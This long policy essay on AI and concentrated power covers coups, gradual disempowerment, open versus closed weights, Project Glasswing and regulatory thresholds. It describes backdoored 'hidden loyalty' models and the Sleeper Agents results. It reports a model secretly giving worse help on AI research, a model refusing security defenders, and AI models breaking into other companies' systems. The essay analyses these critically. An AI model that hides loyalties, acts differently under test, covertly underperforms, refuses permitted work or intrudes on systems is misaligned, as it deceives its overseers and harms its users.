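Open loyalty is the simplest case. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers and police to enforce the decision, and some would refuse. If drones and robots do the enforcing, and their makers have trained them to obey the president even when his orders are illegal, nobody is left to refuse. The president doesn't need to hack the machines because he already commands them.

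Building a hidden loyalty into a model requires more skill. Someone at an AI developer would have to train the model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving that person's interests. 80,000 Hours compares such models to human spies. The danger grows if AI helps to build its successors, because a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to them, and eventually to systems that the army buys.

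Experiments give this idea some support. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This shows that behaviour can be hidden in a model, but not that anyone could hide a loyalty capable of supporting a coup. Such a loyalty would be much harder to build than a response to a date, because it would have to cover many unforeseen situations.

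Exclusive access matters even if the AI has no special loyalty. A few people with much better AI than everyone else could use it to plan, hack into military computers and persuade officials to stand aside. This situation already exists in a mild form, because companies use some models before releasing them.

80,000 Hours concedes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. That record is reassuring, but it comes from a world in which plotters needed many people's help. Elsewhere, a few battalions have occasionally taken a country because the rest of the army didn't intervene. Even if plotters seized one government, they would be far from controlling the world, since no government today makes all the important decisions.

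### Gradual loss of citizens' bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose influence over their governments without anyone plotting it. States now depend on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, which gives officials a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and fights the wars, and AI companies pay most of the taxes, that reason disappears. Elections may continue, but between them the government has less to lose by ignoring what people want.

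Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and need little from their people. Political scientists have long suspected that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power. Norway, the usual counterexample, discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. A country with similar institutions might therefore remain a democracy after losing tax revenue from wages, although Norway still needed its citizens to work.

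*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, plays down the link between taxes and representation, but accepts that competition would make the process hard to stop. If AI does a job better, companies that keep people in it lose business, and countries that do so fall behind. This process therefore differs from a coup in that having many AI companies would not prevent it and might even speed it up.

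The sociological objection is stronger. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people have often noticed a danger and organised against it. He adds that people also respond to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing power to AI could therefore cause upheaval long before AI took it.

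Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete. But resistance works best while people still have labour and taxes to withhold. A general strike would have little effect on a government that did not need its workers. On this view, an early warning is part of the resistance that Jedlička finds missing, and the reaction he describes may or may not come in time.

### Runaway economic advantage

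A company or country could also become so rich that it wouldn't need to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a larger share of income to go to the owners of capital and land if AI replaces workers. Ownership is already much more unequal than income, so people without property would find it harder to catch up by working.

They also use a toy model to show how a small lead could grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy that starts one unit of time ahead of another stays ahead in a fixed ratio. If both follow the curve e^t, the leader is always e, or about 2.7, times as large. But suppose growth itself speeds up and both economies follow the curve e^(t²). The ratio between them is then

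e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is again 2.7 times as large at the start, but about 20 times as large when t is 1 and almost 150 times as large when t is 2. Its lead grows because it reached the steep part of the same curve earlier, even though neither economy has better technology or works harder.

The model leaves out almost everything that might help whoever is behind, including trade, copying and shortages that slow the leader. It shows that a runaway advantage is possible if growth keeps accelerating, which no economy has sustained for long. 80,000 Hours also considers this route speculative and notes that no company today earns even 1% of the world's income.

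Individual fortunes are more immediate evidence. Amodei wrote that John D. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of the American economy in his day, equivalent to about $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. But wealth does not guarantee control. Musk supported California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed anyway.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways in which a leader in AI might make a temporary advantage permanent. It could buy up rare minerals and sites for power stations, file patents on a huge scale, or use its influence to shape regulation in its own favour. Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing the last of these. People who worry about concentrated power therefore have their own reason to look for regulatory capture, and Sacks's charge supports their argument where there is evidence for it.

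### The suspects

A company head could build hidden loyalty into a model, a head of state could command an automated army, and an official could use emergency powers over AI that a legislature granted for another purpose. All three already hold considerable power. A start-up with twenty employees or a graduate student with a downloaded model might do great damage, but neither is well placed to take over a country.

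*The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, includes the leading AI companies among those that might seize power. It warns that if they developed superintelligence, they might do so through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. It also finds no stable balance between AI companies and the American state, and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as evidence.

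In his essay, Amodei ranks the groups he suspects might use AI to concentrate power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next, then undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and then AI companies, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to include because he heads one. He suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile weapons, use their products as propaganda or let individuals use large amounts of compute without supervision.

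A critic can fairly point out that he ranks companies like his own last. The order also suits Anthropic commercially, because it strengthens the case for the chip export controls that the company wants. He ranks companies lower because they lack a state's legitimacy and machinery, so much of what they would need to do to take power is illegal. That is sensible, but the reason is weaker if a company supplies the AI that runs the state's machinery.

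He made a similar admission in an interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, saying he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power was concentrating in his industry "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as an outside force, when leaders like him choose to take part in it. The objection is fair and gives outsiders a good reason to watch Anthropic closely, but it does not refute any of the four premises.

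### Protecting limits on power in an unequal world

Critics can make a deeper objection to the argument without questioning anyone's motives. They can say that wanting to preserve today's checks and balances means wanting to preserve the world they have produced. According to 80,000 Hours, over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. People in either position may not see why anyone should defend the current distribution of power against a technology that could upset it.

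The best reply is that protecting the people in office is different from protecting the limits on them. The American Constitution's limit of two elected terms, for example, has forced several popular presidents to leave. A voter can despise the current president, parliament and judges and still want elections, votes of no confidence and appeals to continue. Kulveit and colleagues likewise worry that people would lose the means of changing existing systems, without arguing that those systems are just.

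People with little money or status have used those means against the powerful. In December 1955 black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began a boycott of the city's segregated buses that lasted more than a year. They made up most of the passengers, so the bus company lost a lot of money. Meanwhile four black women sued, and in 1956 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that segregation on the buses was unconstitutional. Most of the boycotters were poor, and Alabama kept most of its black citizens from voting, but the company needed their fares and a court could overrule the city. AI could weaken boycotts by making poor people's work, and so their spending, less important, and lawsuits wouldn't work against a ruler whom courts couldn't restrain.

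The distinction between office-holders and limits fails when a limit on government mainly protects the rich. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that restricted bakers to ten hours of work a day. The ruling limited the government's power and benefited bakery owners. A rule that makes any change difficult helps people who are content with things as they are, even if it doesn't mention them.

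It also fails when office-holders control the limits, as American state legislators do when they draw the boundaries of their own districts. AI may add another version of this problem. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) examines governments that introduce stable criteria and repeatable checks so that officials can use AI accountably. After an election, new office-holders can study from the inside the criteria that restrained their predecessors, and learn how to do what they like while staying just within them.

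In countries without free elections, there may be few checks and balances worth defending, so telling people there to defend them offers very little. But their rulers still need soldiers, workers and informers, who may one day refuse to obey. People would lose this remaining check on their rulers if the police were automated.

The reply to the accusation therefore works only for limits that people without money or office can use against people who have them. These include elections and a citizen's right to sue a ministry, but not a procedure that only the leading companies can understand or afford, even if its defenders appeal to democracy.

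### If AI is a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a sudden upheaval in favour of what they consider the median outcome, in which AI changes society profoundly but gradually, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Organisations would likewise need years to learn how to use AI, however fast the models improved.

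If they are right, the argument becomes weaker in two places. AI would replace people slowly, giving workers and voters time to respond, and institutions would not fall so far behind. Rapid progress in AI capabilities does not refute their forecast, because it is mainly about how fast people adopt AI.

But Narayanan and Kapoor count concentration of power among the systemic risks that worry them most, along with inequality and the erosion of democratic institutions, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay. They consider these risks more likely than extinction. An ordinary technology can make a few people very powerful, as railways and oil did, so someone can reject every forecast of superintelligence and still worry about concentrated power.

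Amodei answered a version of the slow-adoption argument while discussing jobs. He wrote that slow adoption only "buys us time", that businesses were taking up AI faster than any earlier technology, and that start-ups would replace companies that lagged. His evidence comes from businesses, and armies and ministries may adopt AI more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest when applied to a coup. A general strike loses its power only after AI has spread through much of the economy, but plotters might need AI in just a few military units and government offices. Fear of a foreign enemy could lead governments to deploy it there before testing it properly.

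The disagreement matters most for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience means strengthening society's many defences so that it can absorb harm, while nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they called nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan added that many proposed defences against superintelligence "require a concentration of both corporate and government power".

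That is a serious objection to some calls for caution, and it comes from two people who want democratic institutions protected. It applies most strongly to proposals that would centralise control of AI. A law that protects employees who report wrongdoing, or that makes developers disclose how they train their models, spreads information without centralising control.

### If several developers stay close together

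A second group of sceptics expects competition to keep power spread out. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that self-improving AI may give no lasting advantage, because the improvement may stall or rivals may catch up. Several suppliers would then keep offering customers better models. Open-weight models could spread capabilities further.

Close competition would help most against exclusive access. A company whose rivals are only weeks behind can't count on outwitting them all, and the rivals' models might help to detect a hidden loyalty in the company's own models. Close competition would also make it harder for one company to outgrow the rest of the economy.

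Competition among AI companies would do much less to constrain a head of state. An automated army that obeys the president is dangerous even if ten competing companies built the drones. Amodei similarly points out that several countries might balance one another abroad while each uses AI to repress its own people, like the three empires in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Competition also drives the gradual route to concentrated power, since each company has to replace workers before its rivals do.

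So two of the argument's premises are less closely connected than they seem. Control of the best AI may greatly affect what one company could do, but a government that already has an army and a police force needs only AI good enough to replace them. Proving that the market is competitive therefore answers part of the argument about companies but very little of the argument about states.

### Fear of concentration as a reason to centralise

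People who fear that whoever controls the best AI might rule everyone else may conclude that the right people must build it first and keep others out. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage over every other country, as supporters of a race to build it assume, it would give the owner the same advantage over the rest of its own country. The owner would be a company, a project leader or a part of the security services, and a weapon that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower Congress. A race would also push the project to work quickly and in secret, so the public would have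 no say in how anyone used the superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage for the sake of argument, so their point works only against people who accept that assumption, including those who use it to demand a race. Those people can answer that American officials would be more restrained than Chinese ones. That may be true at the start, but it means relying on the good character of a few people, which constitutional limits exist to avoid.

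80,000 Hours tells an invented story about how such a project could go wrong. In 2029 a company called Apex AI develops AI that can do AI research. The American government, fearing China, puts all national AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies the AI that advises it. When the president later proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. The story illustrates how a government trying to control a company can end up depending on it, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

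Ordinary oversight carries a similar danger. 80,000 Hours warns that giving a government more authority over AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power and easier for officials. Emergencies increase the risk, because states have often used them to take powers that bypass normal democratic checks. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes expiry dates for emergency AI systems, independent boards that can withdraw permission, and compulsory public reports on how the state uses them. These measures would make it clearer when a president had broken the rules, but they would not stop a determined one who controlled the army.

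Amodei has come close to the reasoning that Katzke and Futerman criticise. They quote his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wanted a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he still wanted democracies to be ahead, but compared them to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects. He wrote that democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. His main fear about autonomous weapons was that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggested that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such weapons directly.

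Those limits strengthen his position but don't remove the difficulty. A coalition far ahead of everyone else would still have leaders, and the limits would have to hold when those leaders most wanted to break them. Sacks's slogan that AI is "too powerful to centralize" expresses the same fear as Amodei's essay. Taken seriously, it rules out a single national project as well as a single dominant company, and it counts against Trump's view that a strong president is a sufficient guardrail.

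## Whether spreading AI widely would prevent concentrated power

Many people share Amodei's fear of concentrated power but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that everyone should have frontier AI because no one should control it alone. Sacks sums up this argument in his slogan that the technology is "too powerful to centralize", and others have made the case at length.

### The case for wide distribution

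In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), co-founder of the research group fast.ai, responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. He concluded that a government that insists on such a guarantee would keep the models from the public and allow only restricted services based on them. People inside the companies would still have the full models, which can do far more than the services, and their advantage over everyone else would grow as AI became more powerful.

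Ambitious people would then try to steal the models, train their own, or get jobs that gave them control. A licensing board that decided who could build such models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Howard thought licensing would be a tolerable mistake if progress stalled and most dangerous if AI became as powerful as the advocates of licensing expected, so his argument does not depend on AI being harmless. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses instead, for example by requiring disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. In August 2026, 高 reported that Meta, Nvidia and their allies still wanted rules on uses rather than on the models.

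Parts of the essay are out of date. Howard put the cost of training a frontier model at about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford, but Konwinski put it in the billions by 2026. Howard also thought the public had time to learn before legislating, and cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043, which few people would now offer as reassurance.

Mark Zuckerberg argues in Meta's manifesto *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026) that safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business. He adds that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, and that billions of AI agents serving different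 people should keep one another in check. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Zuckerberg's record is less consistent than his manifesto. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that the manifesto appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. A year earlier, he had written that Meta might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Nolan (2025) in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. He promises in the manifesto that Meta will "resume" releasing some open models, which implies that it had stopped.

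Most of what Zuckerberg offers is free or cheap access to agents that run on Meta's computers. In a blog post criticising the manifesto, Jeremy Daly headed one passage "A terminal to the king's computer". Giving people accounts spreads the benefits of AI, but Meta can still change the model or close an account. Meta gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Nvidia and others published on 24 July, argues that open-weight models create competition among developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. It says this competition keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and it calls a small number of closed models single points of failure. The letter opposes premature restrictions and asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more compute and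 to pay for shared datasets and testing tools.

The list of signatories grew from 25 to more than 270 by 3 August, according to Scott (2026). It includes Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. It also includes a16z, Baker's investment firm Atreides Management, and many companies that sell or rent out hardware, such as AMD, Dell, CoreWeave and Amazon. The hardware companies profit when more people run AI models, and customers who get a model free have more to spend on chips.

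Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, although their best models stay closed, so a company can evidently sign without planning to release its best work. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI has published only two recent open-weight models, both in 2025 (Wheatley, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026), and Anthropic has never published one.

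Altman went further in a podcast, saying that every time humanity has traded liberty for safety "it's been a long-term net loss", according to News Anyway. Seat-belt laws refute that claim, but there are better arguments for open weights.

### What open weights change in practice

The clearest benefit is that users don't need permission. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with a leading American model, which refused because it could not distinguish the defenders from the attackers. The company used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead, according to CO/AI's *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands*. Similarly, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged his team's request for a security scan.

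Governments can cut off access to closed models too. Kahn reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, and that Britain began to study how losing such models would affect it. If a British hospital has already downloaded an open model, neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off.

But the hospital needs somewhere to run it. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter takes only four bits, the model needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which would require more than 40 of the best gaming graphics cards. Most users would have to rent machines from a cloud company, which could also refuse them. They could then take the same model to another cloud company, which customers of a closed model often can't do.

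Open weights also let outsiders study a model directly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But inspecting weights reveals less than reading open-source code, because weights are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read, and developers usually keep the training data private. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, researchers with full access to their models still could not reliably train out the hidden behaviour.

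Users can also modify an open model, for instance by teaching it a minority language or training it on confidential records that stay on site. But they can remove its safeguards too.

Competition from open models holds prices down. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated in July that the median leading open model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% cheaper. Martin Alderson found that the most expensive closed models cost five to ten times as much as open ones per token, the small piece of text by which developers charge. But he noted that open models tend to use more tokens for the same task. If an open model costs a seventh as much per token but needs three times as many tokens, the customer saves 57% rather than 86%. That is still enough to limit how much a leading company can charge.

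### The same model with 1,000 times the compute

Suppose that every organisation has the same model for free. Anthropic rents about 220,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, CO/AI reports. A university department with 220 of the same chips would have a thousandth as much compute. If the department can run 100 copies of the model at once, an organisation with 220,000 chips can run about 100,000.

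The copies are all equally capable, so the extra 99,900 add almost nothing on a question that one copy answers well. But if the work divides into independent pieces, such as reading millions of documents, the larger organisation finishes in a day what takes the department 1,000 days.

The larger organisation has a similar advantage in finding something rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of finding a serious flaw in some widely used program. The department's daily chance of finding one is 1 − (0.99999)^100, or about 0.1%, and the larger organisation's is 1 − (0.99999)^100,000, or about 63%.

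Supporters of open weights have a good answer to this. A thousand such departments would run 100,000 copies between them and would also have a 63% chance of finding a flaw each day, so they could match the larger organisation if they shared what they found. Open-source programmers have long worked roughly this way. But the departments have to coordinate, and everyone who uses the program has to install the repair, while the larger organisation can keep its discovery secret.

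The models also would not stay equal. The larger organisation could use its copies for AI research and decline to publish the improved model. Open weights distribute the AI that exists now, but the people who receive it may not get the next version.

Zuckerberg's own argument relies on unequal compute. He expects the police and the armed forces to keep criminals in check because they will have "more compute to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". That advantage may well work against criminals, but it would also work against peaceful opponents of the government. He also wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models before the public gets them. He warns that a self-improving AI with a fraction of the world's compute could in theory overpower everyone else combined, and his remedy is for Meta and similar companies to build much more compute.

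Even Baker, whose criticism started the August argument, warned a week later of "compute inequality". According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Weighs In As Atreides CIO Gavin Baker Warns* (2026), he thought firms in many knowledge industries might eventually need to spend a minimum amount on AI to stay competitive.

### The "false choice" and the analogy with courts

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argued against Baker that even fully open models do not fix inequality if a few well-funded labs hold the compute, Xataka reported. Amodei agreed that open weights help somewhat, but said they shift power towards whoever has the most compute, "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". He based his charge of a false choice on this, since he thought good rules could restrain the leading companies and still leave room for open models.

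Both men are right about compute, but that is no reason to keep weights closed. If one organisation has 1,000 times the compute and also the only good model, everyone else is worse off than if it had only the compute. Their point is a better argument for governments to spread compute as well. The open-weights letter asks for this, and so does Konwinski. He proposes a research commons funded with public and charitable money, though he admits it could not match the budgets of the largest labs.

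The choice is also false because it leaves out other options. Parth Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, complain that the debate pushes people towards either a few dominant labs or powerful open models without adequate oversight. Daly similarly criticises Zuckerberg for leaving out options such as independent audits, liability and public research.

Whether rules would disperse power depends on who runs them, so Amodei's comparison of good institutions to courts needs testing on a real case.

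Clarence Gideon's case shows what he meant. In 1961 Florida put Gideon, a poor man with a criminal record, on trial for breaking into a pool hall, and the judge refused to give him a lawyer. Gideon wrote to the US Supreme Court from prison, in pencil. In 1963 the court ruled unanimously that states must provide lawyers for poor defendants facing serious charges. At his new trial Gideon had a lawyer, and the jury acquitted him.

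Gideon did not need Florida's permission to ask the Supreme Court to hear his case, though the Court could have declined, and Florida neither chose nor paid the judges. The judges had to publish their reasons, and their ruling protected thousands of people they would never meet. It took some power from the state without giving it to any other person. Yet Gideon had lost his first trial, in a court that followed formal procedures, because the state had a lawyer and he did not.

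In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why this kind of imbalance persists. Insurers and landlords go to court repeatedly, while most people go once. Repeat litigants know the officials, settle cases that might set a precedent against them and fight those that might set one in their favour. A frontier developer that had every new model tested would likewise deal with officials repeatedly. A start-up would be new to the process, and members of the public would have no part in it unless the law gave them a way to object.

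So an AI regulator would resemble a court only if it published its criteria in advance, explained its decisions, and let small companies and citizens appeal to someone it did not control. Those it judges should not choose the judges either. Amodei has welcomed Hassabis's idea of a body modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' regulator. CO/AI notes that FINRA is funded by its members' dues and that the industry holds ten of the 22 seats on its board. Zuckerberg's version has a similar weakness, because Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for its releases, and he controls Meta.

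A regulator that tests models before release also differs from most courts because it would decide who may publish before anyone complains of harm. Howard and Sacks worry about that power to withhold permission. But Sacks's preferred remedy, product liability, depends on judges, so he and Amodei both trust institutions to restrain companies. They disagree about whether that should happen before or after the damage.

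### How far open models are behind

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, though estimates of the gap differ. Wheatley wrote in August 2026 that Chinese developers, nearly all of whom publish their weights, had matched the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei was more cautious, writing in Anthropic's July statement on open weights that the best Chinese models could come within a few months of the best American ones. Zuckerberg thinks that rivals copy innovations within months. Tunguz compared open and closed models from 2023 to 2026 and found that the open ones had never taken a clear lead.

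A gap of a few months partly supports the critics of regulation, because it means that no company has a lasting monopoly on capable AI. The leaders soon lose most of their advantage unless they keep improving. A law against publishing the weights of advanced models could therefore do harm by making that advantage permanent.

But the small gap also makes the case for caution more urgent. Any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model is likely to be available for download within months, without the safeguards. Keeping a model closed therefore allows only a little time for repairs.

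Comparisons of released models understate the advantage of people inside the labs, because the labs also have stronger models they have not released. Zuckerberg already calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and a lead of the same length would be worth much more if AI research sped up.

Amodei attributes some of the catching up to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If he is right, catching up also depends partly on the leaders, and a successful crackdown on distillation would widen the gap. Zuckerberg opposes such a crackdown because he thinks people should be free to learn from anything they can observe.

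### A release that nobody can recall

A company that finds a fault in a closed model can repair, restrict or withdraw it. Once it has published the weights, it cannot remove the copies on other people's computers. The signatories of the open-weights letter acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

They answer that defenders need capable models too, and that many people looking for weaknesses will find more of them. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Amodei agreed that open models strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He denied that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and suggested that in biology an attack might be developed quickly while a defence took years. He wanted both open and closed models tested before release to settle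 such questions case by case.

Neither side can yet show that attackers or defenders would generally gain more, and the answer probably differs from field to field. But waiting too long is easier to correct than publishing too soon, because a developer can't recall a published model. This weakens Zuckerberg's advice on biological risk, which is to adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. By then, any open model responsible would already have spread widely.

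Delay can also do harm, since sick people may wait longer for a drug and leading companies may use the time to entrench themselves. Closed weights can also leak or be stolen, and nobody can recall those either. National restrictions have little effect on models published abroad. Amodei concedes that testing would work only if it were global and even the Chinese government took part. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but judged that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

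### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws to release to everyone. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared such abilities would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Instead of a general release, it set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic (2026) named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

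| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more, on conditions set by Anthropic | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards |
| 1 September | The public | Fable 5.1 |
| By September | Vetted organisations | Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards |

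Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the June expansion, Goldman (2026) reports the public release, and an unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, gives the September details. The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class. Anthropic said from the start, in a statement quoted by WaveSpeedAI, that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to everyone. It still restricts the versions with looser safeguards to organisations it has vetted.

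The security argument was good. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and people who had never heard of the project will be safer once the software's owners fix them. It makes sense to start with companies whose software billions of people use, and those companies are bound to be large. Several of them, including Google, compete with Anthropic. If open models trail by a few months, the first partners also had some time to fix flaws before attackers could download an equivalent model.

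Even so, a private company decided who received one of the most powerful hacking tools in the world, and most of the first recipients it named were already very large companies. A small bank that it turned down could not appeal to anyone. This is a mild form of the exclusive access that worries people who fear AI-enabled coups, though its stated purpose was defensive. Eight of the eleven outside partners later signed the letter in favour of open weights, so early access did not make them defenders of closed models.

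If danger is the real reason for the remaining limits, Anthropic should relax them once people can download equally capable models. A company that kept such limits long afterwards would need a different justification.

### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic's treatment of rival AI developers is harder to defend. When it released Fable 5 in June, its 319-page technical document disclosed that the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, including work on training systems and AI chip design (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users would not know when this happened. Anthropic explained that recent models could speed up their own development, and added that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models.

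Researchers objected loudly, and within about a day of the release the company gave way. It apologised and told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", but it promised only to make the limits visible. Willison (2026) welcomed that promise and wrote that dropping this kind of refusal altogether would have been much better.

This restriction fits the accusation far better than the other one. Slowing AI that builds its own successors is a genuine safety aim, but the limits applied to outsiders while Anthropic was using Claude to write 80% of its own code. A company worried mainly about runaway research would have good reason to limit its own use too. Because the restriction was hidden, a researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model was incapable or restricted, let alone complained.

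Konwinski objected less to the particular decision than to Anthropic's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make", which he saw as a sign that a "permissioned frontier" was coming. Andrew Ng, writing about the same weeks in June in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, named both the US government and Anthropic as powers that could restrict what others did with frontier models. Amodei's comparison with courts is weak in both cases, because the people affected had no independent body to appeal to.

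## Who gains from a safety rule

A published rule can give people something to appeal to when a private company restricts what they do. It can also favour the companies that lawmakers want to restrain, usually because of the cost of complying.

### Compliance as a fixed cost

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. A developer has to hire lawyers, write a safety plan and test each new model whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. If a rule cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's.

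| Developer's annual revenue | Share of revenue that the rule takes |
|---|---|
| $65 billion | About 0.03% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $20 million | 100% |

The first figure is Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026, as reported by Kahn. The cost would be negligible for Anthropic and noticeable for the middle company, and it would force the start-up to close unless the law exempted it. A leading company could therefore support an expensive rule because the rule would hurt its competitors more.

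Delay also harms companies, especially small ones. A start-up with enough cash for a year loses a quarter of that time if it waits three months for permission to release its only product. A large company can sell its other products in the meantime.

### Coverage thresholds in four texts

Lawmakers usually deal with fixed costs by exempting smaller companies through a coverage threshold, a level of revenue, spending or training compute below which a rule does not apply. Training compute is measured in the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American state laws usually set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

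California's governor vetoed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), and the state later enacted a lighter law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, but amendments signed by the governor in March 2026 rewrote much of it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In June Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal aimed mainly at the federal government.

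| Text | Coverage | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53 (from January 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
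| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration and a fee for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Models above 10^25 operations, from developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Tests for four kinds of catastrophic risk, outside evaluation, risk report every six months | Scaled to worldwide revenue, with a possible power to block releases |

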